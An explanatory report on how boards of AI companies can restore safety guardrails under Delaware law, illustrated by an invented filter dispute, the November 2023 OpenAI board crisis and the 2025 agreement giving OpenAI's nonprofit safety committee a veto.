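# Boards of directors at AI companies and their power to restore safety guardrails

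## What a board can decide about an AI company's safety rules

A board of directors has final legal responsibility for running a company. The board appoints and can dismiss management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, who do the daily work. The shareholders own the company and elect the directors, but they do not run it.

At companies that build advanced AI systems, the board's responsibilities include guardrails, which are rules or technical measures that limit what an AI system does, or when its developer may train, use or release it. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for bomb-making instructions and a published promise to hold back a model until it has passed certain tests. The companies write most of these rules themselves and sometimes loosen them, usually because a guardrail slows their work or loses them customers. Reinstatement means restoring a guardrail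 that has been removed or weakened. Several leading developers have given their directors a public mission to protect alongside investors' money, so the board is the obvious body to turn to when management does not want to reinstate a guardrail.

It is less clear whether directors can make such a decision last. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled the episode in the week that Anthropic, a rival developer with an unusual board, first sold shares to the public, and asked who at such a company gets to say no. Part of the answer lies in ordinary corporate law, mostly that of Delaware, the state where Anthropic and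 most other large American companies are incorporated.

### How directors act

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, except as provided in the statute or the company's founding charter (formally, its certificate of incorporation). The section does not list the subjects a board may decide. Switching on a filter or delaying a model is a business decision, so a board can order either without a special safety clause.

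A board can decide a safety question only if the question reaches it, and the board's general power does not ensure that. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in Anthropic's share prospectus that explicitly required a decision on releasing a dangerous model to go to the directors.

A single director can ask questions and inspect records but cannot give orders. The board acts by a vote of its directors. Under the default rules in section 141(b), a majority of the total number of directors must attend for a meeting to be valid (a quorum), and a majority of those present then decides. On a board with seven seats, four directors make a quorum, and if only four attend, three votes decide.

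| Directors present | Votes needed to carry a motion |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | No valid meeting |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 |

Three of seven directors can restore a guardrail over the opposition of the other four if only one or two of those four attend the meeting. If none of them attends, there is no quorum. If three or four attend, the vote is tied or lost. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the motion needs a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast.

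A company's bylaws (internal rules that rank below its charter) may require a larger quorum or a larger majority. Unless the charter forbids it, they may also lower the quorum to as little as one third of the board. On a seven-seat board, three directors could then meet and two of them could pass a decision. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others.

Empty seats count towards the board's size when calculating a quorum. In a case before the Delaware courts, Farley, the last director left on a three-seat board, issued himself 25 million shares and gave himself a salary of $150,000 a year. He had no authority to do either, because one director out of three is not a quorum, and he could not get round that by signing a written consent alone. By the same reasoning, if resignations left a seven-seat board with three directors, those three could not vote to restore a guardrail.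 They could usually fill the vacancies first, because Section 223, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, lets the remaining directors do so even without a quorum, though special rules apply to seats that belong to a particular class of shares.

Directors can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. On a full seven-seat board, one refusal is enough to prevent this. Under section 228, unless the charter says otherwise, shareholders can act in writing with just the votes they would need to win at a meeting, so an owner with 51% of the votes can act faster than a board that is split six to one.

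A majority's decision can also fail because directors were not given proper notice of the meeting. Directors need no advance warning of what will happen at a regular meeting, which is one held on a standing schedule. Potter Anderson's *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* records that the Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule in 2014 to a chief executive whose board had dismissed him without warning. But a special meeting held without due notice to all the directors is unlawful and its acts are void, according to an old authority quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*.

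A court can also undo a board's decision when the directors followed the bylaws. Walter (2025), in *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper*, describes a five-member board on which three directors removed the other two from their jobs as officers. The notice went out about a month ahead, though the bylaws required only three days, and it did not have to state a purpose. But the agenda had promised one of the two men "recognition and role expansion". The court held that the notice was misleading and that both men were still officers.

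Under section 141(c), a board can delegate work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may use the full power of the board as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Within those limits, a safety committee of three could order a filter turned back on by itself. Two members make a quorum, and if only two attend, both must agree. If the resolution that created the committee grants only a right to review and advise, however, the committee cannot order the filter restored.

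As a last resort, the board can dismiss the chief executive. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (Noble, 2015), a shareholder with a majority of the votes had rewritten the bylaws so that shareholders could remove officers directly, and had then declared the chief executive removed. The judge struck down the bylaw, holding that choosing who runs the company is a substantive business decision that belongs to the directors. Shareholders who want a new chief executive therefore have to change the board. In most companies, a majority of the votes is enough to remove directors at any time and for any reason, but where directors serve staggered terms, the default is removal only for cause. Charters can also reserve the election of some directors for holders of special shares, as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic.

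### Whom directors serve

Directors who have the power to restore a guardrail may use it only for reasons consistent with their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of care and loyalty. That duty depends on the kind of organisation they serve.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its own shareholders. A Meta shareholder argued that because most investors hold shares in the whole market, Meta's directors should avoid harming the wider economy even when the harm made Meta richer. Laster (2024) dismissed the claim in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that one company, though a company's founders could write a different duty into its charter.

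A board can restore a safety filter because it fears lawsuits, regulators or lost customers, and courts will rarely question the choice. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains the "business judgment rule", under which a judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even if it turns out badly, as long as most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act with care and in good faith. The same rule also protects a board that leaves the filter off. But directors of an ordinary company who said openly that they were sacrificing profit to help strangers, with no benefit to the company, would have a weak legal defense.

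A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The directors may accept a lower profit for the sake of those people or the public benefit.

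The statute does not specify how directors must strike the balance, and the same section protects almost any choice they make. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under that section, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance.

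In July 2026, a court applied these provisions to the sale of control of a PBC for the first time. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that could lift two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. The price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. The judge dismissed the case, holding that directors selling control of a PBC don't have to seek the best price, unlike directors selling control of an ordinary company. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were independent, and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected.

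The case was not about AI safety, but the protection covers any decision that involves the balance. A PBC board that informs itself before deciding therefore seems equally protected against shareholder claims whether it restores an expensive guardrail or leaves it off. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced the trust that elects part of its board, writing that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

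A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay. In *Oberly v. Kirby* the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". This is formally the strongest of the three duties. For the board of a nonprofit with a safety mission, it makes the dangerous removal of a guardrail a threat to the organisation's purpose rather than one consideration among several.

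Courts may enforce a charity's charter loosely, as the case of Fred Kirby shows. Kirby had run his family's foundation for eleven years as its only member, although the charter required at least three. He then secretly appointed his wife and children and pushed his siblings off the board. The court found that he had broken the charter but left him in place because nobody had proved that he had harmed the foundation financially or profited personally. Judges won't second-guess the wisdom of a charity's directors, just as they won't for a company's.

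### Which guardrails a board can put back

After a board votes to restore a guardrail, someone still has to put it back in place, and how hard that is depends on the type of guardrail.

| Guardrail | What putting it back takes | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the company's servers | An engineer changes a setting | Answers the system gave in the meantime |
| Trained behaviour | A return to an older version of the model, or new training and tests | The same, and perhaps the newer version's improvements |
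| Release threshold | A decision to restore the stricter test | Control over any model whose weights went out under the looser one |
| Published policy | A decision to adopt the old text again | Whatever the company did while the policy was weaker |
| Contract term | The other party's agreement, or the end of the contract | Whatever the customer did under the looser term |
| Charter clause | A proposal by the board and a vote of shareholders | Possibly everything, if the votes have changed hands |

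A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks what users ask and what the model produces. Because it is separate, it is the easiest guardrail to restore, but also the easiest to remove without anyone outside the engineering team noticing. A charter clause is much harder to restore, because that requires the consent of shareholders who may have just voted to remove it. But directors are very unlikely to miss its removal, which takes a formal vote and leaves a public record.

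Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but this behaviour is slower to repair than a filter, which is a separate part. The refusals are spread through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If later training has eroded the refusals, the company can return to an older copy of the model, provided it kept one and its customers will accept it, or it can train the model again and test the result.

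A board can restore a model's safety rules only if the company still controls the model. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. People can then copy the model, run it on their own machines with no connection to the developer, and train it further, including to remove its refusals. Filters on the developer's servers do not affect these copies. The developer can take down its download page, release a safer version or revoke the licence, but existing copies will work exactly as before, so the board loses its power over the weights once they are published.

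### A filter goes off: an invented example

Larkfield is an imaginary AI company, a Delaware public benefit corporation with seven directors, including the chief executive. It runs its model on its own servers, behind a filter that blocks requests for help with making toxic chemicals. The filter also blocks some paying customers in the chemical industry. A manager switches it off, and nobody tells the board.

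Four days later an engineer calls one of the directors. She writes to the chief executive, who answers on day six that his team is adjusting the filter and that the risk is small. The other directors could accept his answer, because Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what an officer tells them, although *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such reports critically. She asks for the change log instead. Section 220(d) gives any director the right to inspect company records for a purpose related to their role, and if the company refuses and she goes to court, the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. Larkfield hands over the log on day seven, and she learns from it that the filter is fully off.

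She drafts a written consent to restore the filter. All seven directors must sign it, and the chief executive will not. The next regular meeting is five weeks away, but Larkfield's bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting on three days' notice. She finds a second director, and they send all seven a notice that lists both the filter and the chief executive's position, so that nobody can later complain of being caught by surprise.

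On day ten, five directors join by video, which counts as attendance under section 141(i). Three vote to restore the filter, and the chief executive and one ally vote against. With that majority, the board orders the chief executive to have the filter running by noon the next day.

He refuses, writing that the current filter would lose Larkfield its largest customer and that he will bring in a better one next month. The order is valid, but the filter is still off. None of the three directors has the password to the servers. They could get the board to instruct an engineer directly, but she would have to defy the person who sets her pay.

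So they call another special meeting, to dismiss the chief executive. This takes three more days, and on day fourteen all seven directors attend. A majority is now four, so the three who passed the order need one more vote. The outcome depends on the two directors who missed the first meeting, since the chief executive can also vote. In Noble's case, the complaint describes a chief executive and two allies who voted to adjourn the meeting before the board could vote on a motion to remove him.

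If the chief executive also controls most of the shareholder votes, he can try to remove the directors by written consent, without a meeting, before they remove him. The chief executive in the 2014 case attempted something like this after his dismissal. Laster, who first heard the case, summarized his claims: he held nearly all the common stock and said he had removed two directors by written consent and filled three seats. A court can decide who holds office under section 225, but Larkfield's filter stays off while the lawyers prepare the case.

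Suppose a fourth director joins the three. The board dismisses the chief executive, and his replacement orders the filter restored, which takes less than an hour. But anyone who got a dangerous recipe from the model in the previous fourteen days still has it. If Larkfield had published the model's weights on day nine, restoring the filter would have protected only the people who kept using the company's own servers.

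### Four questions for the cases

Larkfield's directors had legal power over the guardrail under section 141(a), because it was internal and no other body had a claim on it. Real companies have charters, special shares and parent organisations that change who holds this power, and some decisions about guardrails need the consent of a customer or the shareholders.

Directors need to learn of a problem in time to act on it. Larkfield's board depended on one engineer to phone and tell them. Directors have a strong right to inspect records, but it is of little use if they do not know there is anything to look for.

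The written rules help least in judging whether directors will use their power and whether management will obey. Three directors were willing to give an order, but perhaps too few were willing to dismiss the man who ignored it. Directors may depend on the chief executive for information or for their seats, or they may simply believe him.

A company can nearly always turn a safety filter back on, though that doesn't undo whatever happened while it was off. It can't recall published model weights once someone has downloaded them, so a board's vote on releasing weights matters only before the release.

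## OpenAI, November 2023: the board that dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power its research needed, so in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

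By late 2023 the main operating business was OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company for employees and investors owned most of it, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, owned a minority stake. Neither stake came with a vote on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the whole group. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose new directors themselves. In its announcement of Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that the independent directors held no equity.

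On paper, few directors of any technology company had more freedom to act than OpenAI's. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of them could remove any director without warning or a meeting by signing a written consent. OpenAI's chief executive could not block a written consent by refusing to sign it, as the chief executive of the imaginary Larkfield could.

The number of votes needed to remove Altman fell from five to four during 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the nine-member board. Of the six remaining directors, Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company. Brockman was both its president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University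 research center. Only these four might vote to remove Altman, so all of them would have to agree.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### From Friday to Tuesday

At about noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors removed Altman on a video call, after giving him five to ten minutes' notice. They also removed Brockman from the board, though they wanted him to stay on as an employee. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had little warning.

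The board said in its public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no other reason and no example. Brockman resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. An internal memo then ruled out "malfeasance", which left employees with an accusation of dishonesty but no details.

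By Saturday, Microsoft and several venture capital firms were pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed it and, according to press reports, agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He could not say which side made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

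After the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at the time was "definitely" no.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati was working to bring Altman back, two days after the board had declared its "utmost confidence" in her. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

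Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman their own new AI research group. On Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote to the board threatening to follow them there unless every director resigned and the two men returned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed, including Sutskever, who apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, one of the firms that wanted Altman back, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty, how many for the money and how many because their colleagues had.

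The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

| Date | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman (chair), D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
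| 17 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the deal of 21 November | Bret Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Lawrence Summers |
| March 2024 | The same three, plus Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo |

Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers was an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

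### What the directors held against Altman

Most of the evidence on motive comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The main participants testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, and OpenAI's in making the old board look incompetent. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's side used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility when he testified.

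Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behavior related to his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her best-known example is the release of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. In a May 2024 interview, she had also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

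Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about not hearing of it beforehand. She also objected to a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Her testimony calls for caution because she has children with Musk and his lawyers called her as a witness. However, she sent Altman a warm message of support on the day he was dismissed, so she was not simply his enemy.

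McCauley described a structure that could not work without honest reports from management. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, one of the complaints was that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever also disliked the paper and said that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave.

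The most detailed document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he knew about them.

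OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, challenged the memo's evidence. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her account of why Altman left an earlier job without checking it with the colleague who had told her. He had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

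On many points Sutskever knew only what Murati had told him, so their evidence is closer to one account than two, even though both were senior and described the same behavior. Reuters reports that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The directors' own experience of not hearing about ChatGPT doesn't depend on either of their accounts.

Murati stood by her criticisms at the trial. She said Altman had undermined her and told people what they wanted to hear, and that the problems persisted after he returned. Yet she called her criticism "completely management related", and she had wanted him back in 2023. Her criticism was consistent with wanting him back if she thought the alternative was the company's collapse.

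The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Altman had agreed to, and a committee of the new board oversaw it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. According to Stokel-Walker, the investigation attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published no written report. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis told the court that she was most troubled by the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

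WilmerHale's lawyers had more time than the old board, but the directors who hired them had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Without a published report, outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and that he was too far removed to judge the investigation. The people who dismissed Altman would mostly agree with the finding about their motive, since they also said they had stopped trusting him.

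### The Deployment Safety Board

Two of the disputes concerned a guardrail, the joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose job was to review powerful models before release. The DSB was separate from the board of directors. Its methods were fairly improvised, though Toner testified that they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

In the first case, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, through its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had evaluated it. Campbell described this at the trial. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents early, so that people would reliably follow the process as the technology grew more powerful. TechCrunch lists the episode among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

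OpenAI's directors could not have fixed this by themselves. They could order their own management to insist on the DSB's review, and perhaps to withhold the next model until Microsoft agreed, but they had no authority over the people who ran Bing. The review required both companies to comply, so for the directors it worked partly like a contract term.

The second case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the DSB did not need to review a new model. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker's reporting that the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

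Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked his expert on nonprofits, the former Columbia law dean David Schizer, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on the assumption that there was no review, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Murati charged only that Altman had made a false statement about whether the model needed a review. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but when Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he did not know. He added that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review either.

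There is sworn testimony that the release in India bypassed the DSB, while the claim that GPT-4 Turbo did so rests on a lawyer's contention. Even the narrower charge matters to a board, because if a chief executive can tell his chief technology officer that the lawyers have waived a safety review when they have not, directors who rely on his reports have little chance of finding out. They might believe for months that a guardrail was in force after someone had bypassed it.

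### Whether the board had any real power

Many people concluded from the five days that the board's authority had been an illusion. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they lost to people who had no vote over them. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean that Microsoft had complete control, and told the court she found it "terrifying". Stokel-Walker concludes, more mildly, that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look.

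Altman got his job back, however, because the directors agreed to give it to him. No court set the dismissal aside, and no investor could vote the directors out, as a majority shareholder of an ordinary company could have done. Sutskever changed his mind on Monday, but the other three remaining directors could still have outvoted him and kept Shear in charge, unless the bylaws counted the two empty seats towards a quorum. They also won concessions in return for agreeing. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for four months, and an outside firm examined his conduct.

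The directors could not make anyone stay. If they had held out, they would have kept the nonprofit, its charter and its existing models, but most of the people able to build the next model might have gone to work at Microsoft. Microsoft's directors serve its shareholders, and OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no say over what its former staff built there. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in for that reason. Toner seems to have thought that losing the company could still be the right outcome. Whether holding out was the better choice depends largely on whether the same people would have been more dangerous at Microsoft than at OpenAI.

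The board's power was real but much narrower than the documents suggested. In practice, the directors could choose only a chief executive whom the staff would work for. The same limit would apply to any order about guardrails that the staff would quit over.

### How the directors went about it

Sutskever's deposition partly supports the view that the board had real power and used it badly. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His memo had suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he could not recall discussing this with the other directors. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman, a serious misjudgement for someone who had worked with them for years.

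Murati was more critical, testifying that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that "the board had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors badly needed her support because she had supplied much of the evidence and they had put her in charge. If they asked her beforehand to commit to supporting them, she either declined or withdrew her support before the weekend was over.

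A more careful board could have interviewed the witnesses, hired a law firm before the vote instead of after it, and waited for the share sale to close, but each step would have taken time and revealed the plan to more people. The directors needed all four votes, and if Altman had heard of the plan and persuaded one of them to change sides, the board would have split three to three. Giving examples in public might also have exposed the employees who had come forward, and Toner has said that many feared retaliation. Employees with shares to sell and jobs waiting at Microsoft might have revolted even if the board had explained the dismissal well.

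These reasons explain the board's silence before the vote better than its silence afterward. By Friday afternoon the directors had no plan left to hide from Altman, and the ChatGPT story would not have exposed any employee, because it had happened to the directors themselves. They could have told the staff that day, but Toner told the story publicly six months later, when it could no longer affect the outcome. No one can know whether it would have changed many minds among the 745, but the directors gave those employees almost nothing to weigh against losing their chief executive and their share sale.

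### Whether it was about safety at all

The directors did not vote on a safety rule and gave no safety reason in their statement. Shear, whom they had just hired, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Together with WilmerHale's finding and Murati's description of her complaints, this is good evidence that the November 2023 dispute was about management, and that people who cite it as proof that boards cannot enforce guardrails overstate what it shows.

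The directors would answer that honesty was a safety matter, because nearly everything they knew about the models came through management. McCauley told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee the company beneath it, and that its "primary way to do that was being called into question". She expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever also linked honesty to safety, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". The DSB episodes support them, because someone skipped a safety review in one case and, by Murati's account, misdescribed it in the other.

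The OpenAI case is also relevant because any board order about a guardrail ultimately depends on the power to dismiss the chief executive. Larkfield's directors needed that power when their chief executive refused to turn the filter back on. Once a chief executive has survived one dismissal, he or she has less reason to fear another, and directors who watched their predecessors leave have more reason to hesitate before attempting it.

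Still, a narrower order would have threatened far less than dismissing Altman did. The same four directors could have told management to hold GPT-4 Turbo until the DSB had reviewed it, and they would have won the vote four to two even with Altman and Brockman against them. The order would have delayed the model but left Altman in his job and the share sale intact, and it is hard to imagine 745 people threatening to resign over that. Altman might not have obeyed, however, and directors who doubted his reports would have needed someone else to tell them whether he had.

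Campbell testified that in 2024, under the new directors, OpenAI closed both her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. The old board might also have closed the teams. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's governance failures were a reason for stronger government regulation, and that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake.

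## The 2025 agreement that gave OpenAI's nonprofit a veto on safety

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members were four directors (Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman) and five senior technical employees. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. It had no power to order changes, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review his own management's work.

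After the review, Altman left the committee. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become independent under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Management would brief them on safety tests of major models, and they could delay a release until their concerns were addressed. But they would exercise this power "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release.

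The answer may be in a written consent that all the directors gave on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but OpenAI has not published it. A year later, two state attorneys general based the committee's powers on that document.

### How the attorneys general became involved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, investors had balked at leaving control with a nonprofit board after the events of November 2023.

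OpenAI needed more than its investors' agreement, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both states had a say. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee and the general counsel of the policy group Encode, urged both attorneys general to intervene. The campaign's *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025, argued that giving up control would violate the special duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries.

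In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain replied that control alone was not enough, because the public benefit corporation's directors would have only the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests unless its certificate of incorporation put the mission first.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI agreed to the final terms in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, after a review of more than a year. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists nearly the same safety conditions as the MOU. With both states' consent, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26%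 of the PBC, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

### The safety clauses

| MOU clause | What it provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares |
| 8 | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Other business decisions keep the ordinary balance |
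| 9 | The SSC has an approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions | A separate contract sets the terms |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings and receives its papers | The chair has no vote there |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | The clause does not mention training |
| 14 | A second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year | All the other directors may serve on both |
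| 19 | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes | California gets notice, not a veto |

The Foundation's control comes from the Class N shares in clause 2, which are separate from its 26% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Clause 7 protects this arrangement. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create other shares that can vote for directors, except for some issued in acquisitions.

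Clause 8 largely resolves the campaign's objection of May 2025, but only for safety and security. When the PBC's directors decide a safety question, the certificate forbids them to consider the shareholders' financial interests. But a director who sincerely believes that people benefit from getting a powerful model early can still vote to release it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the share price influenced the vote.

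The approval right in clause 9 needs a contract because the SSC is part of the nonprofit but supervises the PBC. Before October 2025 the nonprofit managed the for-profit business directly, so a committee of its board could give the business orders. The PBC now has its own board, and although the nonprofit is its controlling shareholder, a committee of the nonprofit has no automatic authority over the PBC's staff.

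Clause 11 lets the SSC demand further safeguards for a model, or stop its release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it. The framework contains OpenAI's own rules on dangerous capabilities, and its thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs before release. Management therefore cannot take away the committee's power by loosening the thresholds.

The attorneys general also required the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the requirement but noted that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate, and it is not.

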